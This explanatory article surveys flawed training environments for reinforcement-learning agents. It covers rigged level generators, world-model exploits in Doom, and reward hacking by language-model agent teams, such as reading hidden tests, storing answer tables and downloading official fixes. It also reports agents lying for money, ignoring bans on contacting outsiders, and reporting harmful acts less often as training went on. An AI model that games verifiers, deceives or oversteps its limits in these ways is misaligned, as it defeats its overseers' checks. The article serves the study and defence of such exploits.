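| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarding the generator for failure | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

The generator had no built-in description of a maze, so this is a real gain over placing blocks at random. The agents still failed most of their attempts, and all three methods worked well when only the number of blocks changed. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) addressed weaknesses in the original method, partly by adding bonuses that kept the generator's and the agents' choices varied. The changes raised its performance to that of rival methods that store and replay difficult levels.

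### The robotics version that failed

In the same 2020 paper, Dennis and colleagues applied PAIRED to a simulated hopping robot. The generator applied extra forces to the robot's joints at every step instead of building a level in advance. A generator rewarded only for the robot's failures drove the robot's return to zero once it was allowed to use full strength, while PAIRED kept the task feasible and produced a robot that coped better with unfamiliar settings for its body and surroundings.

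Dharna and colleagues later collected an account of a failed robotics experiment by the same team. The generator could change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving. It appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This corresponds to the rigged level in the third row of the earlier table, and the reward for it is just as high.

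It is not known how the generator could have told the two agents apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once the agents had learned to move differently, the robot's position and speed alone might have revealed which one was in control, and the generator could have applied stronger forces in states typical of the protagonist. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the generator could recognise. Nobody reports a test of either idea. Training succeeded with the hopping robot, which also had forces applied to it at every step, so a generator that acts during the episode does not always cause this failure.

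The guarantee would not have protected the experiment. The proof treats the generator and antagonist as one player, so it allows them to cooperate. They cannot cheat as long as the antagonist and protagonist face the same settings, but a generator that responds to an agent's movements can give each agent different settings without breaking any rule in the code.

A simple fix would be to set the whole sequence of forces before the episode and apply it to both agents. This would also test whether an agent's advantage depends on the generator recognising it, because such an advantage should then disappear. However, the generator could no longer push the robot when it is off balance, which may be the most useful thing to practise. Methods that generate levels at random and replay the ones with the highest regret avoid the problem because they have no trained generator that could favour either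 agent.

### When the opponent decides how hard a level is

PAIRED was designed to train one protagonist, and its two agents attempt each level separately. In a competitive game, however, a level's difficulty depends on the opponent. For example, an arena without walls is dangerous against an opponent that charges straight ahead, while a maze of winding corridors is harder against one that lies in wait. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) illustrated this in *MAESTRO* with a table of an agent's regret in four levels against three opponents.

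| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A program that chose the level and the opponent separately would pick level 3 and opponent C, which have the highest average regret, and that pair gives a regret of 0.4. The agent's worst weakness is level 1 against opponent A, with a regret of 0.6. The program would miss it because it looks only at averages, and level 1 is tied for the lowest average.

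MAESTRO therefore searches for pairs of opponents and levels. Its opponents are frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training, and for each one it stores a separate list of the levels in which the current agent showed the most regret. The copies have to be frozen because regret recorded against an opponent that keeps learning soon goes out of date. For a training game, MAESTRO favours the opponent whose list contains the highest regret, but gives every other opponent at least a small chance, and then draws a level from the chosen opponent's list. At other times it generates a random level and measures the agent's regret only to decide whether to store that level.

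The researchers tested MAESTRO in LaserTag, where two players hunt each other through a grid of walls, and in a two-car racing game. They compared it with six combinations of existing methods for choosing levels and opponents, using 13 LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks that were new to the agents. MAESTRO's agents did best overall in both games. On average across four LaserTag levels and across three tracks, they also beat specialists trained only on the test level for the same number of updates. This is the clearest evidence here that varied training is worthwhile even for an agent that will only play on one level.

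Early in LaserTag training, MAESTRO selected larger and larger grids, because the agent still had to learn to find its way through mazes. As stronger opponents joined the collection, large mazes began to produce less regret, and MAESTRO moved to smaller grids with many walls, where the players met sooner. No designer set this schedule, and one based on maze size would have gone in the wrong direction.

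Samvelyan and colleagues limited the method and its guarantee to two-player zero-sum games, leaving cooperative games and larger groups for future work. Larger groups would at least make the table much bigger. With 100 levels and 20 stored opponents, there are 2,000 pairs to compare. If the agent faces three opponents at a time, there are 800,000 combinations (100 × 20³), counting each opponent's position separately.

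### Training inside a learned model of Doom

All these methods use a hand-written program for the physics and rules. A world model replaces that program with a neural network trained on recordings of it. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent entirely inside such a model and then tested it in the original environment, a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player earns a reward of 1 for every step it survives, up to 2,100 steps. The task counts as solved if the player averages more than 750 steps over 100 games.

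Training began with recordings of 10,000 games by a player that acted at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die, based on the current frame, the player's action and its memory of the game so far. Finally, an evolutionary algorithm trained a very small third network, the controller, to choose the player's actions. The controller trained only in games generated by the world model, including the monsters and their fireballs.

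In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some simulated games. If a fireball began to form, the player could move in a way that put it out. Movement has neither effect in the real Doom. The world model had learned from a player that moved at random, and the controller had found movements that led the model to predict a harmless future.

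The controller could also read the world model's memory. It received 64 numbers describing the frame and another 1,024 from that memory, which helps determine what the model predicts next. The controller could therefore learn which memory contents come before a fireball and which movements change them. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. In the real game, the controller still received the same kind of numbers, but they no longer influenced the monsters.

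The researchers added randomness to make the model harder to exploit. The world model predicts a range of possible next frames, each with a probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the less likely ones occur. For a choice between separate options, a temperature τ usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the model gives a monster a 2 per cent chance of firing at each step, that chance falls to 0.04 per cent at τ = 0.5, which is less than one shot in a full game, and to practically zero at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1.15, it rises to 3.3 per cent.

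| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired, so the controller had nothing to learn. It survived nearly every game in the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than a player acting at random, which survived 210 steps. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller survived longer in the real game than in the model. Its results varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 steps. At 1.30, the average was lower, but the standard deviation was only 139 steps.

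The randomness reduced the problem but did not correct the model, which still could not keep track of how many monsters there were. It probably helped because an exploit often needs a precise series of predictions, which chance now interrupted. The designers still needed the real game, because the scores from inside the model alone would have led them to choose a temperature of 0.1, the worst setting in the table.

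### Rules that nobody wrote down

Dharna and colleagues note that learned models are increasingly replacing hand-written environments. This changes how a designer can correct errors. The code for the faulty corridor lacked one comparison, which a programmer could add. A world model has no line of code that makes monsters fire, so the designer can only collect more recordings, retrain the model or make it less predictable.

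A convincing picture does not show that a learned model has the rules right. Ha and Schmidhuber found that their compression network reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's walls in detail but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered in a car-racing game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore defines a world model's error by its effect on planning rather than by how closely the model fits the data. Measuring that effect requires knowing what the agent will try, which depends on the model it trains in.

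An environment is harder to model when several agents are learning in it. Stooke and colleagues point out that, from one player's point of view, the other players' actions are part of how the world changes. A model trained on recordings of a game therefore also learns how the recorded players behaved. If those players always stayed on the ground, the model has no basis for predicting what happens when one of them climbs a box. If they were beginners, the model will keep simulating beginners after the real players have improved.

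Designers could instead have the model predict only the physics and let the current agents choose the actions. The recordings would then have to cover combinations of actions, including two agents crossing in the same step or one agent moving a box while standing on it. Random players would rarely move a box while standing on it, because they would have to climb a ramp first. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between training the agent and recording its new behaviour. This should help here too, but each new strategy would again lead the agents into situations the recordings don't cover.

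Having a language model write an environment as ordinary code avoids some of these problems, because the rules stay the same from one step to the next and people can read, test and correct them. But the code can still contain the kind of omission that made the corridor faulty. If the model tends to leave out a particular case, it may do so across many of the environments it generates, and in the tests if it writes those too. Designers would still have to define what makes an environment worth keeping, and the rigged level shows how a reasonable score can select a useless one.

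Learned models are easier to trust when their mistakes are easy to check. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to test an agent that has already been trained. Given a possible starting configuration, the model simulates the episode, including the agent's own actions, and predicts whether the agent will fail. This lets a tester try many configurations without running the environment each time. A false alarm does little harm, because the tester can run that configuration in the real environment and see the agent succeed. A missed failure is more serious, because the tester has no reason to run that configuration.

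## Teams of language-model agents in shared computer workspaces

A language-model agent with access to a computer's command line can do much more than a hide-and-seek agent, which could move, grab and lock objects. It can run any installed program, write new ones, and read or change most of the files it finds. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train teams of these agents in environments that consist of a shared file system, a set of tools, a message board and a verifier, the program that checks the agents' work and assigns their reward.

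Such a workspace is still a partially observable stochastic game. Its state includes every file, running program and message, and an action is a piece of text that may contain a command. The transition function is the operating system together with all the other software on the machine, very little of which the environment's designers wrote. The reward is also less secure, because a verifier may run on the same machine as the agents or rely on files they can edit. In hide-and-seek, hiders could not change the code that checked whether a seeker saw them.

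The agents have also learned about compilers, test suites and version control from text before this training begins, so they may try an exploit in their first session. Memorised facts can spoil a task too. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which agents bet on cricket matches. Their bets won 61.8 per cent of the time, against 57.5 per cent for a well-calibrated market, as one would expect if the model had memorised some of the results.

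### One reward for the whole team

Avalon-M1-Mini, the model in that study, has 120 billion parameters. Its developer, General Reasoning, trained it to work as a small firm. One agent, the CEO, receives the task, plans the work and hires up to eight specialists, giving each a role and a set of tools. The specialists share a file system, post on message channels and can read one another's full work logs. Every agent runs the same neural network, so a "Data Engineer" and a "Quantitative Analyst" differ only in the text they have received.

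The team's reward is the sum of everything its members earn. In most environments, the training algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same task. In the usual form of this method, an attempt with total reward R has the advantage

A = (R − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training makes everything the team members wrote in that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The algorithm doesn't estimate who contributed what.

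Suppose one team in 16 finds an exploit worth 1 point and the others score 0. That team's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. The agent that found the exploit receives the 3.9, as do the CEO that hired it, the colleague that shared the trick and another agent that spent the session on something irrelevant. Once half the attempts use the exploit, the advantage falls to 1. Training therefore reinforces each successful attempt most strongly while the exploit is rare, and it would reinforce an equally rare honest success just as strongly.

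Zarov and colleagues trained the model in 147 environments, including 48 for software, 22 for science and education, and 21 for finance. The environments contained 2.2 million tasks, but training used only 30,509. Each attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end. The researchers therefore favoured tasks that gave unfinished attempts partial credit, such as for the proportion of tests passed.

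The trained model scored 39.0 per cent on a benchmark of advanced mathematical proofs when working with up to eight specialists, compared with 23.8 per cent for a single agent. Much of the benefit came from doing more work. On the 11 benchmarks where the team did better, a single agent that had to write as much recovered about four-fifths of the overall gain but took about three times as long.

### Repairing the environments during training

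The researchers checked the environments before and during training, and made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code. Every one to three days, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts, which are recorded runs of agents through tasks.

The researchers checked for events that should be impossible, such as a task ending twice, for warning signs, such as an agent reading the grader's files, and for large groups of runs with identical scores. For each environment's three best runs, they also rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and examined what it did.

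This last check is the most valuable because nobody has to suspect a particular exploit first. The StarCraft designers also discovered their agents' trick only by looking at the behaviour. But the audit could still miss an exploit that has an ordinary score and no known warning sign.

All of this is the account of the developer, General Reasoning, which trained the model, built most of the environments and carried out the audit. It plans to release repaired versions of popular public environments. The figures below count the environments that needed each kind of repair, not how often agents used the flaws, and some environments appear in several rows.

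| Flaw | Environments repaired | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages contained reference answers | 60 | Report only correctness, scores and counts |
| Agents could recover the solution from files, history or the network | 14 | Remove later versions and restrict the network |
| The submission passed the work to an existing program | 15 | Inspect the source code and the build |
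| The submission contained a table of stored answers | 2 | Generate new test cases for each build |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 | Give no credit for what guessing would earn |

The most common and simplest flaw was revealing information that the environment was supposed to hide, including the names of tests. SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of programming tasks, responded to every failed submission by naming the hidden tests and showing which had passed. After the repair, it gave only the overall result and the counts.

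Many programming tasks are made by restoring a real software project to a point before a bug was fixed and having the agents fix it. But version control stores a project's whole history, and the workspaces in two public collections, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, included that history with the original programmers' fix still in it. In 519 of the 2,698 tasks in another collection, the finished code was on the project's main branch. The researchers rebuilt the stored histories so that they ended where each task began.

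In other tasks, a team had to build a program from scratch in a particular language. One team submitted a database server supposedly written in Rust, but the Rust program only started another server written in Python. A sandbox, which restricts what a program can access on the machine, should have prevented this. But the sandbox had never worked, and the grader had run submissions without it and given no warning.

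The stored answers came from a task to write a C compiler. The agents had access to the test programs and to an existing compiler, gcc, which the build needed for its final steps. To catch memorised answers, the environment also tested each submission on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent ran gcc on the public programs, stored the results in a table, and matched them to the copies in a way that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt scored 289. When the programs were altered more thoroughly, the table missed 98.6 per cent of them, but Zarov and colleagues regard using new programs for each build as the only complete fix.

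### Scores that reward guessing

A program that always gives the same answer can earn points when most test cases have the same correct result. In one environment, the task was to write a graphics driver, and failure was the correct result for 93 per cent of the visible cases in one group of tests. A driver that always reported failure on that group got about 80 per cent of its score from doing so. The three best submissions all did this and scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best driver that didn't use this shortcut scored 0.37. In another environment, 53 of 225 runs ended with exactly the score that a program gets by printing "error" every time.

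A scoring formula can give no reward for constant answers and still reward random ones. In a task about cryptographic software, where a good program accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones, the environment had this flaw because it multiplied the two success rates. The researchers' fixes for tasks of this type include Youden's J, which adds the two rates and subtracts one.

| Program | Valid inputs accepted | Invalid inputs rejected | Product | Youden's J |
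|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Works fairly well | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Works perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row is an invented example. A program that accepts inputs at random with probability p scores p(1 − p) under the product rule, which is highest for a fair coin. Under Youden's J it scores p + (1 − p) − 1, which is 0 for every p. The researchers calculated that a coin-tossing program would have earned about 12,200 points under the old product rule, eight times as many as their own partly finished solution.

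They now test each scoring rule on programs that always pass, always fail, return nothing or give a constant answer, all of which should score about zero. These tests take little effort and need no trained agents. The coin-tossing program shows that the list should also include random answers.

### Why exploits moved elsewhere

Agents can still be rewarded for finding a solution elsewhere after it has been removed from a project's history. After Zarov and colleagues removed solutions from the project histories in OpenSWE, agents in 24 of 66 runs downloaded the project or its fix from the internet. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The two groups of runs may also have differed in task difficulty, but the gap is a strong reason to expect the behaviour to spread.

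Some tasks need to download software or pretrained models, so the researchers could not always switch off the network. They therefore set rules outside the sandbox for which sites and files the agents could reach in each task, and tightened them before the agents' first command. Even a trusted software library could supply the answer if it offered a later version of the project the agents had to repair, so the rules had to exclude those versions while allowing everything else the task needed.

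In hide-and-seek, the hiders closed some of the seekers' exploits. Here the designers blocked the agents' exploits, and the agents' next move depended on what had been blocked. Zarov and colleagues concluded that a repair should secure the property the task is meant to have. When a task requires a program written from scratch, they check its source code, libraries and build process. Watching the program run is less reliable because one that calls an existing server can behave exactly like one written from scratch.

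They also assume that agents will use every capability the environment exposes. The designer therefore lists what the agent can read, change and contact, and treats all of it as a possible way to earn reward, rather than guessing which exploits the agent is likely to find. Because the agents had administrator rights inside the sandbox, the researchers trusted nothing in it. They kept reference answers on another server, brought in hidden tests only for grading, and checked from outside whether important files had changed.

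Agents can exploit even a safeguard. The researchers considered refusing to grade a submission whenever its sandbox failed to start. But an agent could then have broken the sandbox on purpose to avoid a bad grade, so the researchers recorded the failure without cancelling the grade. Some of their other safeguards blocked honest submissions and needed fixing.

Having several agents in one workspace also caused ordinary programming errors. In 24 environments, agents working at the same time could interfere with one another through shared files, counters or graders, just as Alice and Bob could step into the same square. The fix was to let only one agent use the resource at a time. Another 49 environments had faults that ended runs early. If an environment records such a crash as a score of zero, training discourages whatever the team was doing, even if the work was good.

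### More managers and more reviewers

As training progressed in 15 environments that involved building software, "lead" roles rose from about 1 to 11 per cent of the specialists hired. These lead engineers used tools for producing work twice as often as the other specialists and spent 6.5 per cent of their tool calls on co-ordination, compared with 31 per cent for the rest. The others read a lead's work log 15 times as often as they read another colleague's.

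The share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. The share of plans that gave each agent a separate component fell from 71 to 36 per cent, while the share in which some agents built and others tested or reviewed rose from 22 to 49 per cent. Similar shifts appeared on tasks outside the training set, so the agents had learned more than habits suited to particular environments.

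It is less clear that the shared reward produced these results. Zarov and colleagues imposed the CEO role and penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, and the model had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about how human companies organise software work. They acknowledge that these choices and the model's earlier training may have influenced the results. They also did not train a single agent in the same environments with the same amount of computing for comparison.

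More peer review should reduce honest mistakes, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce reward hacking. A reviewer receives the same reward as the rest of the team, so training encourages it to catch bugs that lower the score but not to object to exploits that raise it.

### Refusing harmful acts without reporting them

Zarov and colleagues tested ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200 of training, in three scenarios that gave groups of agents a chance to do harm. They ran each scenario 30 times with each version. One scenario, a cyberattack, recreated a July 2026 incident in which none of the agents alerted a human.

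| Harmful act | How often agents reported to humans at step 50 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | Every run | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Signing a falsified safety report | 68% of agents asked to sign | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Joining an attack on a model-hosting service | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150, none from step 186 |

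The agents almost always refused to take part. None took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at every stage at least 99 per cent refused to sign the report. But reporting fell and stayed low in two of the three scenarios. In the third, it fell and then recovered, with no statistically significant change between steps 50 and 200.

Failure to think of reporting does not explain most of the decline. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in at least 97 per cent of runs up to step 180, but by that step agents alerted the team in almost no runs. For the last three versions, the researchers used a different model to control the agents urging an attack, but reporting had collapsed before that change.

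Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but say their experiments do not test this. The explanation is plausible, since messaging an outsider takes time and earns no reward within the time limit. But reporting was also unrewarded in the safety-report scenario, where it recovered, so the lack of reward cannot fully explain the decline. Training a second copy with a reward for reporting would be an obvious test, and the researchers plan experiments of this kind. A comparison with an agent trained alone would show whether the shared reward matters.

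These scenarios were artificial and did not test whether agents report flaws in their own training environments. Still, they give designers little reason to rely on a team to mention an exploit it has noticed, so someone has to read the rollouts.

In a separate test of co-operation, agents chose how much of an allowance to contribute to a common fund, and adding a punishment stage raised contributions. Without it, average contributions peaked at 81 per cent at step 100, dropped to 31 per cent at step 150 and ended at about half. With it, they stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout training.

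### Rules in prompts and rules in code

A designer can tell an agent not to do something or make the action impossible in the environment. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of rule in a simulated town of the same name. It placed ten language-model agents in each of five identical copies of the town for 15 days. In four copies, all the agents used the same model, and the fifth had a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools, had to earn energy to survive, and could pass laws by vote. Unlike the Avalon agents, they were not being trained, so their behaviour changed only through what they remembered and what happened around them.

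The town's constitution, the agents' instructions and the tool descriptions forbade theft, violence and arson, but the tools for stealing, punching and burning down buildings still worked. The program did enforce the rule that agents could vote only at the town hall. It rejected any attempt to vote from elsewhere, whatever reasons the agent gave.

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own report on the experiment, gives the number of crimes in each town.

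| Model | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

The same written rules therefore had very different effects depending on the model. Leaving the forbidden tools switched on made sense for an experiment about obedience, because it let researchers observe whether agents would commit arson when they could. But since no town made arson technically impossible, the experiment cannot show what agents would have tried if it had been blocked.

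The Claude town's zero is also less impressive than it looks, because it counts only punches, thefts and arson. Akkil and colleagues separately confirmed 18 cases in that town of agents lying to obtain money, more than in any other town. The agents typically claimed to have no money when the town's accounts showed that they did. The researchers classify such lies as breaking no explicit rule, although their list of prohibitions includes deception. A program can't easily block false statements, but this particular lie would not have worked if agents could see each other's balances.

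Emergence AI also claims that Claude agents in the mixed town learned coercive behaviour from their neighbours. The evidence for this is thin. Claude agents committed three of the counted offences in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. The change among Grok agents was much larger and in the opposite direction, from offences in 4.6 per cent of actions when they lived only with each other to 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. The totals are also uncertain, since Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237 offences in the mixed town, not 352.

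The published figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each version several times and saw the same general pattern, but they make no statistical claims about the models. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best. Adrian Kosowski, a computer scientist quoted in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, warned against reading too much into single runs.

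Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It builds agent systems for businesses, and its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told the technology news site Verdict that such systems need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification. An agent cannot take an action that the program reliably blocks, so the basic case for rules in code does not depend on the crime figures. The Avalon audit shows the limits of this argument, because a block protects only the route it covers and someone has to know which routes exist.

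In September 2026 the company released a sequel with newer models and staged emergencies, including phishing attacks and false information. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents acted on unverified claims and voted to "kill" another agent. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, agents in all seven towns that faced the phishing attack recognised it and warned the others, but some still interacted with the malicious content or saved it to memory as useful information.

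The sequel also came closer to comparing the two kinds of rule directly. In a town run by Claude Opus 4.8, the agents decided, without being told to, to contact people outside the simulation, and four people replied. Inc. Russia reports that the agents continued through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions, and stopped only when the researchers removed their ability to reach anyone outside.

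This is a single episode in one town, and the magazine does not describe the other restrictions. If some were technical blocks, the agents may have found ways around those too. The final block also led the agents to conclude that there was no point in continuing. They took a collective "vow of silence" and exchanged about 81 per cent fewer messages, a side effect the researchers had not asked for.

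## Searching an environment for missed behaviours

Designers discovered most of the flaws described so far when agents exploited them during an experiment. They can also search for flaws in advance, for instance by having agents look for unintended behaviours that the environment permits. Most research on such searches tests one agent at a time, and most of the research from 2026 concerns coding tasks, so it applies only partly to environments with several learners.

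### Learning agents as game testers

Game studios often test new levels with scripted characters that follow a navigation mesh, a map of the ground where designers expect players to walk. These characters never try to walk through a wall, so they can't discover that a wall isn't solid. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) instead used learning agents that moved freely, as a player would. The agents received a reward for getting closer to a goal and an equal penalty for moving away.

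In one test level, Bergdahl and colleagues left out a wall's collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes it solid. The scripted character took the intended route around the wall, but the learning agents soon found they could walk through it. Another level had five places where a player would get stuck. The researchers marked on a map where each agent was when its time ran out, and all five places stood out.

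The researchers had added these flaws themselves, so they knew what to look for. Walking through the wall also brought more reward, and trained agents would have had no reason to do it otherwise. Maps showed the agents spread evenly across the level early in training and concentrated near the shortest route at the end. A designer should therefore save these maps throughout training, because a fully trained agent visits only the places that help it.

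### A clean test and a stronger agent

NetHack, the dungeon game mentioned earlier, has a character called the Oracle several floors down. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) included a task in which the agent had to find her. The original agents found her in only one episode, by luck, so a designer who checked those runs for exploits would probably have found nothing wrong.

*Motif* (2023) introduced a stronger exploration method that rewards an agent for events a language model considers promising. According to Dharna and colleagues, its agent succeeded at the Oracle task 40 per cent of the time, but did so by making its character hallucinate. In NetHack, hallucination makes creatures look like other creatures, and the code that checked for success accepted a nearby creature that looked like the Oracle. *Motif* then changed the task so that success counted only if the character was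 not hallucinating. The agent could still solve it, though less often.

The loophole had been in the task all along, but earlier agents were too poor at exploring to use it. Even for a single agent, a clean test can miss rare exploits. If the agent uses an exploit with probability p in each attempt, the chance of seeing no exploit in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Fifty clean attempts therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only values of p above 5.8 per cent. If p were 0.1 per cent, a training run with 25,000 attempts would still contain about 25 exploits. For a stronger agent, p may be much higher, and testing the weaker agent can't measure the difference.

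### An agent whose job is to cheat

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi searched for exploits in its language model's training tasks. Many tasks asked the model to fix a bug in a software project, and in early experiments it sometimes looked up the published fix instead. Xiaomi removed leftover files and later versions of each project from the coding environments and restricted network access. It then gave a "hack agent" examples of past exploits as a starting point and had it search for remaining ways to cheat.

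The hack agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training. The company closed them and reran the agent, repeating this until the agent found none in any environment. As the Oracle task showed, this stopping point depends on how capable the searching agent is. Xiaomi acknowledges that the model might discover new shortcuts as it improves, so the company also audited runs throughout training. In coding tasks, a language-model grader cancelled the reward for confirmed exploits, which stayed below 2 per cent of runs. With about 25,000 runs per training step, even 1 per cent would be 250 exploits a step, and the reported rate excludes any that the grader missed.

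Such graders can miss many exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 artificial coding sessions, about half of which contained exploits. It measured performance by F1 score, which penalises both missed exploits and false alarms. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it judged sessions one at a time and 63 per cent when it compared several. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent on an evenly split set. Xiaomi's grader also compares several attempts, and newer models may do better. But comparison worked best when most of the sessions contained no exploits, so it would help least once an exploit had spread.

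### Loops of attack and repair

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the repairs as well as the search. They first had three leading models attack 1,968 tasks in which an agent works at the command line. The models could not see the verifier's code, but they found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16 per cent. Another language model decided which successful runs were exploits, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand.

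The number of exploitable tasks differs across three papers from overlapping groups. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports 331 out of 1,860, while Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report 409 out of 1,860. All three papers report 3,632 exploit runs, so the differences probably come from how the researchers counted tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the share of exploitable tasks is 15 per cent in one paper and 53 per cent in another. The audits show that exploitable tasks are common, but the exact share is uncertain.

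In Zhong and colleagues' repair loop, an attacker agent tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, and a fixer agent changes the verifier to reject the exploit. A solver agent then attempts the task honestly, and the program discards the change if the solver fails. The attacker next tries the repaired verifier, and the loop ends when three attempts in a row fail or the budget runs out. The loop repeats because a task may have several flaws. For example, in one task that asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions, agents found three unrelated ways to fake the display.

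The attacker in the loop can read the verifier's code, but the agents that the verifier will later score cannot. In KernelBench, agents write programs for graphics processors, and the score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program. An attacker that had read the code slowed down the reference program and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code did not use this exploit in any of 49 attempts.

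After the loop, Zhong and colleagues tested the repaired verifiers with a stronger model than the one that had built them.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Following a published exploit | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Devised by the model | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Following a published exploit | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench | Devised by the model | 39% | 17% |

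KernelBench was the easier case because its tasks share one verifier, so a repair for one task protects the others. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests. The loop can repair only what its attacker finds, and people had devised all eight published exploits used on Terminal-Bench. Zhong and colleagues say that some of these exploits require creative leaps that agents currently miss. Some flaws can't be repaired in the verifier. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the sandbox the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

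### Confirming an exploit by running it

An attacker's submission may pass the tests because it solves the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, therefore ran each passing submission alongside the project's official fix and counted it as an exploit only if the two behaved differently. The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bugs in real software.

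Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to have broken 14 tasks, but in three of them it had only produced the official fix, which left 11 tasks, or 22.4 per cent. With the same instructions, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 broke an average of 57.8 per cent over three runs. Both models had seen part of the official fix so that they could avoid it. When Rajan withheld that part from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing attacks turned out to be the official fix, and the rate fell to 32.0 per cent. An audit that counted every passing attack as an exploit would have wrongly included those fixes.

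The method compares behaviour on only six to 12 inputs per task, so it can miss a difference. It can also count a valid alternative as an exploit, because two good fixes may behave differently in cases the bug report doesn't mention. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs the bug report described, Sonnet 5.5's average fell from 57.8 to 21.8 per cent.

Rajan also tested verifiers without an attacker, by corrupting correct answers in known ways and checking whether the verifier still accepted them. In a set of 40 scientific tasks, five verifiers accepted wrong answers, including one that gave full marks when some of the results were replaced with invalid values. An agent that spent up to an hour per task looking for exploits in the same benchmark found none, although it finished four of these five tasks. Rajan explains that attackers look for shortcuts, while corrupted answers reveal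 tolerances that are too loose and parts of the answer that the verifier never reads.

### Planted flaws

When a search stops finding flaws, designers still don't know how many remain. If they plant some flaws themselves, they at least know those were there to find. To measure how often models cheat, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a small file system with planted flaws to a collection of text games. A program recorded every use of these flaws, so no person or model had to judge the runs. They tested 12 models in runs of three games each.

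| Planted flaw | Players | Runs in which models used it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | 1 | 34.8% |
| A file containing the answer | 1 | 12.7% |
| A file containing the opponent's instructions | 2 | 17.5% |
| A file that adds text to what the opponent reads | 2 | 3.8% |

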